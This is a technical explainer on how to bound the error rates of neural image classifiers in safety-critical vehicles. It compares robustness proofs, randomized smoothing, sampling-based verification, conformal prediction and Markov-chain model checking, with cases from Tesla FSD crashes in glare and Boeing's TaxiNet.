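The proof settles it for changes of up to 2 levels, and weather changes an image by much more. In a simple model of fog, a share *t* of the light from an object reaches the camera and the fog supplies the remainder:

brightness in fog = *t* × clear brightness + (1 − *t*) × brightness of the fog

A dark coat with a brightness of 40, seen through fog with a brightness of 200, appears at 56 if 90% of the light gets through, a change of 16 levels. To keep the change within 2 levels, at least 98.75% of the light would have to get through, and most people would not call that fog. A smear on the lens that covers only 1% of the frame can also take an image out of the proved set, even if the other 59,400 values are unchanged, because the limit applies to each value separately. The theorem remains true in both cases, but it does not cover the images the camera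 is now producing.

Engineers could write the fog formula into the specification and prove that the classifier finds the pedestrian for every *t* from 0.7 to 1. This may be easier to prove than a claim about 60,000 independent changes, because only *t* varies. But the proof would cover only fog that is equally thick everywhere in the frame. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters the light of headlamps, and someone would have to notice each of these effects and add it to the specification.

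An unfamiliar object is a harder case, because a local proof starts from an image that people have already labelled. If no labelled image shows a person on a mobility scooter, no neighbourhood contains one. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design of the Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. A proof that the software conformed to its design would not have covered those people either.

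A proof or a measured miss rate also stops applying when a manufacturer updates the network's weights. Proofs and stored test images then have a practical advantage over fleet miles, because engineers can rerun a verifier or a test set on the new version before releasing it. To replace the fleet data, the cars have to drive the miles again.

### Teslas in glare and dust

Federal investigators have documented a failure of this kind in cars on the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and is installed in about 2.4 million cars. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Tesla added software meant to detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' view.

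The agency identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records then showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. These are false negatives in the sense used for the pedestrian classifier. Glare made two parts of the system fail together, since one missed the vehicle and the other did not recognize the glare. An engineer who had measured a 5% miss rate for each part and multiplied the two rates would have expected both to fail together 0.25% of the time. Because the failures share a cause, the true figure could be as high as 5%.

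These findings are not final. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows it was still asking Tesla for data in July. Nine crashes alone do not give a crash rate, which would also require knowing how far the cars drove in glare and dust.

A proof of local robustness around clear images would not have revealed the problem, because low sun changes large parts of a frame by far more than any radius that verifiers can handle. An overall miss rate would probably have hidden it, because severe glare makes up a small part of all driving. Separate miss rates on labelled images of vehicles in glare and in dust would be most likely to expose it, together with a second rate for the software meant to detect an impaired view. About 300 separate encounters in glare, all detected, would support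 a miss rate below 1% in that condition. A fleet of this size would almost certainly encounter that many very quickly.

Someone has to find and label those encounters, though. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla began work on an improved version of the degradation software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

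## Combining proof and sampling for a single classifier

A verifier can prove that a classifier finds the pedestrian in every image near one test image. Engineers can attempt such a proof for each image in a test set and count the successes. Where proofs take too much computation, engineers can test random images near each test image instead, or change the classifier so that random samples are enough to support a proof. Some of these similar-sounding guarantees hold for every image near a test image, while others hold only for most of them.

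### Worst-case misses in 1,000 pedestrian images

In the running example, the classifier recognised 988 of the 1,000 pedestrian images. Suppose the engineers choose a perturbation radius ε and run a verifier and an attack program on each of the 988.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Missed without any change to the image | 12 |
| Recognised, but an attack within ε succeeds | 50 |
| Recognised, but neither the attack nor the proof succeeds | 38 |
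| Recognised and proved robust at ε | 900 |

An image is a worst-case miss if the classifier answers "no pedestrian" for it or for any image within ε of it. The engineers have a failing image for 62 of the 1,000 images in the sample, and proofs that 900 others are not worst-case misses. The remaining 38 are undecided, so the worst-case miss rate in the sample is between 6.2% and 10%.

The 900 proofs give a certified accuracy of 90% on these images, and the accuracy under attack is 93.8%. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under attack can never be below certified accuracy, since no attack can succeed where a correct proof exists. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that both figures were 39.5% for a network on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 2/255, so no photograph was left undecided. At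 1/255, the network still classified 102 photographs correctly under attack. A new verifier proved 100 of them robust, and α,β-CROWN proved 98.

The engineers can extend the result beyond the 1,000 images with the Clopper–Pearson calculation. Whether an image has a failing neighbour is a fixed fact about the image and the classifier, so the number of worst-case misses follows the binomial distribution under the same conditions as the number of ordinary misses. They don't know the exact count, so they take the lower limit for 62 and the upper limit for 100, which gives a 95% interval from 4.8% to 12.0%. The upper limit says that

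for *x* drawn from *D*, given that *x* contains a pedestrian: Pr[ *f*(*x′*) = "no pedestrian" for some *x′* within ε of *x* ] ≤ 12.0%

The proofs deal with "some *x′*" and the sample deals with the probability. More computing time could help only with the proofs. If the verifier proved all 38 undecided images robust, the upper limit would fall to 7.9%. Lowering it further would take more images.

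The 12.0% is an upper bound on how often an attacker who can change every value by up to ε could make the classifier miss a pedestrian. Without an attacker, the ordinary miss rate of about 1.2% is the better estimate.

### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

Most papers report certified accuracy at the same few radii, such as 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' published results for the six networks used in the Challenging Certified Training tasks. The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones, which gives the highest possible worst-case accuracy.

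| Images and radius | Network | Correct without changes | Proved | Undecided | Proved or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
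| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

The first two rows show why the undecided images matter. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network may be more robust. The wide network's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, a range that contains the standard network's entire range. Ranking networks by certified accuracy therefore partly ranks them by how easy they are to verify.

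According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), methods based on the Lipschitz constant give the best results at radius 8/255, better than those of the networks in the 8/255 rows. A network has Lipschitz constant *K* if its margin never changes by more than *K* times the distance between two images. An image with a margin of 0.8 in a network with *K* = 1 therefore keeps its class under any change smaller than 0.8. The proof takes one run of the network and one division, but finding a small enough *K* is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid value, but in an ordinary network the product is so large that the proved radius is nearly zero. Researchers therefore design networks in which each layer provably never increases distances.

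### A majority vote under noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a different method, which needs no analysis of the network's formula. The paper builds on two earlier ones and proves the best possible version of the guarantee. The method turns a base classifier *f* into a smoothed classifier *g*. Given an image, *g* returns the class that *f* would choose most often if random noise were added to every brightness value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

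Nobody can compute the vote over all possible noise exactly, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound *p* on the probability of that class, by a method that errs with probability at most 0.001.
4. If *p* exceeds one half, report the class and the radius *R* = σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise abstain.

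The second step uses fresh copies for the same reason that engineers test a classifier on images they did not use to choose it. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than its mean plus *z* standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) = 2.29.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels, and *f* classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a frame as "pedestrian". The lower bound *p* is about 0.989, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. The smoothed classifier then outputs "pedestrian" for every image within that distance of the frame.

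The theorem works because noise blurs the difference between two nearby images. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance *d*, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by *d* too, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. *f* may lose votes only to the extent that they differ. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and that it leaves the class with a vote share of

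Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ )

In the example, the share starts at 98.9%. It stays at or above 90% after a shift of 0.25, and at or above 61% after a shift of 0.5. At 0.57 the lower bound falls to one half, and the class could lose the vote. The argument assumes nothing about *f*, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier to handle.

The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on its probability is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This is the same calculation as for a test with no misses, but with an error probability of 0.1% instead of 5%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a program that always gives the same answer. A radius of 4σ requires a unanimous vote from about 218,000 copies, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

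### What the smoothed guarantee covers

The 0.001 in this procedure is the probability that the random noise causes the procedure to report too large a radius. It is not a share of the neighbourhood, because if the radius is right, *g* gives the same answer for every image inside it. An engineer who certifies 1,000 images at this setting should expect at most about one wrong certificate. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 are right, she can lower the error probability to 0.00005 per image, which reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.72σ.

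Smoothing measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so its neighbourhood is a ball instead of the box that most verifiers use. A radius of 0.57 allows a change of 146 brightness levels in a single value, or about 0.6 levels in each of the 60,000 values of the running example. Changing every value by 2 levels produces a distance of 1.92, so smoothing would need at least that radius to cover the neighbourhood *S* from the earlier sections. With σ = 0.5, even 100,000 copies that all receive the same label give a slightly smaller radius.

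The noise can also harm recognition. In the first ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. A distant pedestrian a few pixels wide and slightly lighter than the road could easily disappear in noise of 64 levels. The engineers would have to measure the miss rate of *g* separately, because 1.2% is the miss rate of *f*.

A car would also have to run the vote on every frame. In 2019, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, long enough for a camera recording 30 frames a second to take four or five more. With 100 copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. The theorem does not rule out abstaining. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who moves an image to just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and make the procedure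 abstain most of the time. A braking system that treated "abstain" as "no pedestrian" would lose the theorem's protection.

With more than two classes, the simple radius can be too cautious because it assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses a fuller formula, σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ), which uses the probabilities of the two most probable classes. If these are 45% and 20%, the simple formula gives no radius, and the fuller one gives 0.36σ. For a classifier with only "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the two formulas give the same radius.

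### Smoothing since 2019

The first smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. Later researchers raised these figures mainly by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev tested such classifiers with 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.001. Their own method chooses σ separately for each image.

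| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for all images | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen per image, classifier adapted to it | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zero in the first row follows from the number of copies. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 3.2σ, or 1.6. A higher σ allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small radii.

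If σ is chosen for each image, an attacker could change the image so that the classifier chooses a different σ. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice stays constant near the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up. Lean, a program that checks mathematics step by step, has checked the proofs, so they have had more scrutiny than most verifiers' code.

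The gain on ImageNet is modest. The paper reports improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over an earlier method that also varies σ. Using σ = 0.5 for every image does better than the new method at all three radii, though the new method has the advantage of still certifying 17% of images at a radius of 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certifying one image took 22.6 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

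Some papers summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. In the running example, a program that always answers "no pedestrian" misses every pedestrian, but it gets the largest possible radius, 3.8σ, on the 9,000 empty images and zero on the 1,000 others, for an average of 3.4σ. Doubling σ doubles this average without changing any of the program's answers.

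Smoothing is no longer the only way to certify classifiers on large images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion weights on ImageNet, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. Their layers rotate, reflect or shift the data, which keeps distances unchanged, so the bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants stays fairly tight. They report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. The certificates use the same kind of distance as smoothing but involve no random noise, so they have no error probability, and a car would need to run the network only once per frame.

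### The failing share of a neighbourhood

Smoothing uses random draws to prove something about every nearby image. Other researchers accept the weaker conclusion that the original classifier fails on at most a small share of nearby images. Mangal, Nori and Orso argued in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (2019) that correctness properties of networks should be probabilistic. They wrote that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. They added that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every possible input.

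The point about training is a reason to expect failures somewhere, but it does not show that a given neighbourhood contains one. Once training ends, the network is fixed, and verifiers have proved many neighbourhoods free of failures. The point about unlikely inputs is stronger and fits certified accuracy well. The bound of 12.0% is probabilistic, but it still covers every image near each typical one.

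Mangal and colleagues also suggested combining sampling with a mathematical analysis of the network, to avoid drawing images from regions where failure is impossible. Suppose a verifier has shown that any failures must lie in a particular 1% of a neighbourhood. An engineer who draws 3,000 images from that part and finds no failure can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of it fails, and so less than 0.001% of the whole neighbourhood. She would need 300,000 images to get the same bound by sampling the whole neighbourhood. Mangal and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis in a two-page paper and did not test it on any network.

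Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built PROVERO, a tool that relies on sampling alone. The user sets a threshold θ for the failing share, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the failing share is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Either answer is acceptable if the share falls between θ and θ + η.

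The obvious method is to estimate the failing share to within the tolerance, but this takes many draws. For a threshold θ = 10%, tolerance η = 0.1% and error probability δ = 1%, the standard formula requires 12 × ln(1/δ) ÷ η² draws, or about 55 million. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for one large network. Far fewer draws are often enough. If no image in the neighbourhood fails, 44 draws can show with 99% confidence that the failing share is below 10%. PROVERO saves time by testing hypotheses about the share instead of estimating it, and it can check large networks within an hour without access to their weights.

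An attacker, however, needs only one failing image, and PROVERO can answer "yes" where a search that follows the gradient would find one. Baluta and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies:

- **Smoothing depends on the share.** Suppose one base classifier has its nearest failure far from the image, but failures fill most of the ball. Another has a failure close by, but failures fill only a small part. The majority vote built on the second is right, and the vote built on the first is wrong.
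- **The share is related to the smallest harmful change.** They searched for the largest radius at which the failing share stays below a very low threshold, and found that it correlates strongly with the size of the changes that leading attacks need.

The first reply is correct, but it applies to a classifier that takes the vote. The second reply makes the measure useful for comparing networks, but a correlation guarantees nothing about a particular image. Baluta and colleagues also caution that their radius technically differs from the distance to the nearest failure.

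The bound also depends on how the engineer samples the images. PROVERO allows any distribution she can sample from, and a uniform one makes every image in the neighbourhood equally likely. Real camera noise is stronger in some parts of a frame than in others and may affect adjacent pixels together, so if 0.1% of images fail under uniform sampling, the share could be higher or lower under a particular camera's noise.

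### The smallest harmful change for each image

Certified accuracy depends on the radius the engineers pick. Two classifiers might both have a certified accuracy of 90% at a radius of 2 brightness levels, but at 3 levels one has 88% and the other has 40%. To see such differences, researchers can look for each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the classifier provably keeps the right class.

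Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimated this value for 12 widely used MNIST classifiers, on up to 100 training and 100 test images each. They searched 200 possible radii from 0.001 to 0.399 by repeatedly narrowing the range. If the verifier proved a radius safe, the critical ε was at least that large, and if it found a counterexample, the critical ε was smaller. They ran two verifier queries at a time, with a limit of one hour each. On the training images, the search took about 12 queries and almost two hours per image. For 61 of the 2,301 combinations of image and network, an unfinished query left a range of possible values for the critical ε, and they recorded the lower end.

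For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical cumulative curves. With about 100 images, the test detects only fairly large departures, and it is not very sensitive to the few images with the smallest critical values, which matter most for safety. The result may be specific to simple networks. Most of the networks they trained on attacked images did not fit a log-normal distribution, and for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, verification took too long to give reliable curves.

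There was no significant difference between training and test images, so the curves appear to carry over to new images from the same source. An image that is easy to attack on one network is usually, though not always, easy to attack on the others, so an engineer cannot assume that a second network would catch what the first one misses.

*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, reduces the whole curve to one number. The user states a permitted share of failures, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the radius at which exactly that share of correctly classified images has a smaller critical ε. The user no longer has to choose a radius in brightness levels, which few people outside the field could do sensibly. In the running example, an attack succeeded on 50 of the 988 correctly classified images, or 5.06%, so the measured margin for a permitted share of 5% is slightly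 below ε. For a permitted share of 10%, the margin is at least ε, because even if all 38 undecided images failed, the share would be only 8.9%.

The sorted critical values directly give a confidence interval for the margin. With 100 images and a permitted share of 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second smallest value to the eleventh smallest. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough images. With 20 images, the formula gives the interval from the smallest value to the fourth smallest, which contains the true margin only about 63% of the time, mainly because there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 images belongs to the most fragile 5%.

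If the values are log-normal, every image helps to locate the curve, and the interval is narrower. In tests on three MNIST networks, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, against at least 200 with the sorted values. This saves considerable time, because each image takes almost two hours. But the narrower interval depends on the values being log-normal, and Bosman and colleagues found that they were not for most of their networks trained to resist attacks. The sorted values would be a safer choice for an engineer using one of those networks in a car.

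### Sets of classes instead of a single answer

Conformal prediction also combines a mathematical theorem with a sample, but it makes no claim about neighbourhoods. It turns the classifier's scores into a set of classes that contains the true one at a stated rate, such as 95%. The calibration step needs labelled images that played no part in training:

1. For each of 999 such images, compute one minus the score that the classifier gives to the true class. A large result means that the classifier found the truth surprising.
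2. Sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest, since 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new image, return every class whose score is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

If a traffic sign scores 0.60 for "limit 50", 0.30 for "limit 80" and 0.10 for "limit 100", the set contains the first two labels. A controller can then choose an action that is safe for both.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted order. It has a 95% probability of falling in the first 950, in which case the set contains the true class. The argument holds for any classifier, but a poor one returns larger sets. Sets that always contain every class meet the guarantee but give no information.

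The 95% coverage applies to all images together, so the failures may all be in one class. In the running example, a tenth of the images contain a pedestrian, and a method with 95% coverage could leave "pedestrian" out of the set for half of them. The engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately. With 999 pedestrian images and a target of 99%, they would include "pedestrian" whenever its score is at least the tenth lowest score among those images. A new pedestrian image falls below that score with probability at most 10 in 1,000. If every set that contains "pedestrian" counts as a detection, this method is equivalent to choosing a decision threshold with a known limit on the miss rate.

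That limit is an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 999 images, the true miss rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Using the fifth lowest score instead of the tenth gives engineers 95% confidence that their own threshold keeps the miss rate below 1%, but it causes more false alarms.

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration images and the new image is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but an image chosen by an attacker or a frame from a different mix of driving conditions does not. The taxi service has a larger share of night driving than the test did, so a classifier with a threshold calibrated on the test mix could miss well over 1% of pedestrians.

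## Using measured error rates in a proof about the whole system

How often a car hits pedestrians depends on its speed, its brakes and later camera frames as well as the classifier's miss rate, so a threshold that limits misses to 1% of pedestrians is not enough to determine the risk. Engineers can calculate the risk with probabilistic model checking, which computes the exact probability that a system described by states and transition probabilities satisfies a stated property. They take the probabilities for the camera and the classifier from a confusion matrix, so the calculation is a proof about the model that relies partly on measurements.

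### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller then steers left, right or straight on, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line, which puts it off the taxiway, or if its heading is more than 35 degrees from the line, which makes it hard to steer back.

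Analysing the camera, the network and the weather mathematically was out of reach, so the researchers replaced all three with a table of probabilities:

1. Divide the possible situations into a small number of states. Five bands of distance and three of heading (left, straight and right) make 15. TaxiNet's numerical estimates go into the same bands, which turns it into a classifier.
2. Run the network on labelled images of each state and count its answers. The test set had 11,108 images.
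3. Divide each count by the number of images with that true state, to get the probability of each answer in each state.
4. Write the controller and the movement of the aircraft as rules. For example, if the aircraft appears to be on the line and pointing left, the controller turns right.
5. Join the table to the rules. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the chain reaches a failure within a given number of moves.

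The confusion matrix for heading was:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

TaxiNet recognizes a left heading with probability 0.957 but a right heading with probability 0.516. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes the difference.

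Suppose the aircraft starts on the line and points straight ahead. If TaxiNet never erred, the aircraft would stay on the line. With the measured tables for heading and position, the controller has a 61% chance of going straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and points right. From there, the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The probability of failing this way on the second move is therefore about 27% × 3.7%, or 1%.

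Multiplying out the published tables and rules for three moves gives a 1.7% probability of a heading failure and a 0.9% probability of leaving the taxiway. These risks are very high for three moves, but the model is crude, since a single turn shifts the heading by a whole band. The calculation is more useful for showing where the risk comes from. Nearly all the failures begin with a drift to the right, because TaxiNet classifies almost a third of straight headings as left and the controller turns right to correct an error that does not exist. An engineer could not have learned this from the overall heading accuracy of 70%.

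The method scales well to large networks because the size of the table depends on the number of states, not the size of the network. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse a horizon of 30 steps on a laptop. The frequency of each state in the test set does not matter, since the rates in each row are calculated from that row's own total and the chain determines how often the aircraft visits each state. But the images within a row must be a fair sample of what the camera would record in that state, including the light and the weather.

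### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which rejects images during operation if the network is less likely to be right on them. They ran TaxiNet on 5,554 other images and used decision trees to look for patterns in its internal values that went with large errors (more than 1 metre or 5 degrees). One pattern occurred in 755 images, and TaxiNet made a large error on all of them. The guard rejects any image that shows one of the selected patterns, and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

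The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 test images (82.1%). TaxiNet got the heading right on only 42% of the 1,983 rejected images. The researchers built a second confusion matrix from the images that passed. The last two rows below come from multiplying out the two sets of tables.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Heading accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| Position accuracy | 62% | 66% |
| Right heading read as right | 51.6% | 63.2% |
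| Right heading read as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Heading failure within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Off the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The guard raises accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it roughly halves both risks because it removes more than half of the cases of one especially dangerous error. In these cases, TaxiNet classifies a right heading as left, and the controller steers further right. A different guard with the same gain in accuracy could have made almost no difference to safety.

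### Confusions that never occurred in the test

TaxiNet did not classify a left heading as right in any of 2,101 images. In the Markov chain, this error therefore has a probability of zero, however long the aircraft taxis. By the rule of three, the test supports only an upper bound of 0.14% on the error's probability. The error would be dangerous because the controller could turn an aircraft that already points left even further left.

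Nine of the 34 entries in the heading and position tables are zero. The bounds are weakest near the edges of the taxiway, which have the fewest images. TaxiNet never classified an aircraft in the outermost left band as right of the line, but only 398 images show an aircraft in that band, so the upper bound on the rate of this error is 0.75%. If TaxiNet made this error while the aircraft was pointing straight, the controller would probably steer it off the taxiway.

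Replacing the zero for heading with 0.14% makes a second, fatal left turn about 20 times more likely, raising its probability from 0.004% to 0.09%. The total probability of a heading failure within three moves rises only from 1.71% to 1.73%, because the drift to the right is much more common. In a system without that drift, the confusions that nobody has observed could account for most of the remaining risk.

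A table by Păsăreanu and colleagues shows that TaxiNet confused positions on the left and right in eight of about 7,000 images, four in each direction, although their text says it does not make such "blatant" errors. A smaller test set could easily have missed errors this rare.

They also note that a formal proof could guarantee that such a transition never occurs. The probabilities of the common errors would still come from the counts, because a proof about the network cannot supply them. The proof would justify the zeros, which no finite number of images can do. However, a verifier would need the set of all images that the camera might record when the aircraft points left, and nobody can specify that set in terms of pixels. Proofs around the 2,101 test images would rule out the confusion only for images close to those. The researchers did not attempt a proof for TaxiNet.

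The other entries are uncertain too, because they come from samples. The 10.7% for right headings read as left, for example, has a 95% interval from about 9% to 12%. To account for this uncertainty in the final result, the researchers used FACT, a tool that treats each entry as an unknown and computes a confidence interval for the probability of failure. Within two hours, FACT could not get beyond a horizon of 4, which allows three moves, and even that required leaving out the zero entries. Including them would have raised the number of unknowns from 17 to 26, and in one comparison it increased the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds. The researchers defend the omission by showing that it barely affected the interval for heading failures at a horizon of 3, but that does not show that it would be harmless over a long taxi route.

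### Errors that persist from frame to frame

At every step, the Markov chain draws a new answer from the table, regardless of what the network answered a moment earlier. Real errors often persist, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose a pedestrian classifier has a miss rate of 1%, and the car hits the pedestrian only if the classifier misses her in ten frames in a row. The result depends on how likely one miss is to follow another:

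| Probability of a miss after a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 1% |

All four classifiers have the same miss rate, so an engineer can't tell them apart by counting errors on single frames. If she assumes the errors are independent from frame to frame, she may conclude that the car will almost never hit a pedestrian, when in fact it hits one in a hundred.

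The independence assumption also matters for TaxiNet. If errors are independent, the probability of a heading failure within two moves is about 1%. At the other extreme, if TaxiNet always repeated its first answer on the second image, every mistaken turn would be followed by another in the same direction, and the probability of failure would be 39%. The true probability is presumably between these figures, but a table of single-image errors cannot narrow the range.

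The guard has the same weakness. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But if glare from low sun causes the first rejection, the next image will probably have it too. If rejections always persisted, the system would abort on almost 18% of its first readings.

An engineer can model persistence by making the previous answer part of the state. For TaxiNet, 15 situations and 15 possible previous answers would give 225 rows, averaging only 49 images each. The images would also have to come from continuous recordings so that she knew which answer came before each one.

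### Taxiing in bright and dark conditions

Some of the persistence comes from conditions that engineers can identify, such as lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into a bright set and a dark set. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, TaxiNet put 964 bright images in the correct class and 44 in the class for an aircraft on the line but pointing left. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. The tendency to steer right unnecessarily therefore comes mainly from the dark images.

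The researchers made a separate confusion matrix for each set and joined two periods of 20 moves each. Unlike the earlier study, they counted position and heading errors together, so the tables also show how often the two coincide. They required only a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight, and assumed the worst possible start otherwise.

| Light in the first and second periods | Probability of failure within 40 moves, at worst |
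|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright or dark at random on every move | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the original method, which uses a single table for all images. Its failure rate is close to the average across runs if half are bright throughout and half are dark throughout, in which case about 29% would fail. But it is wrong for every actual run, because the light on a taxiway does not change at random between one image and the next. An airport that used the system only in bright light would have a tenth of the risk shown in that row, and one that used it mostly at night would have nearly twice that risk.

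Engineers cannot always predict the order in which conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore derived a bound for any order. They look for a condition on the state of the aircraft with two properties: an aircraft that meets it fails during the next period with a probability of at most ε, and an aircraft that survives the period still meets it. The probability of failure over *k* periods is then at most

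1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright periods alone, they proved this with ε = 1%, which gives a bound of 9.6% over ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they proved it with ε = 30.6%. The resulting bound of 97% over ten periods is valid but gives an engineer almost no reassurance.

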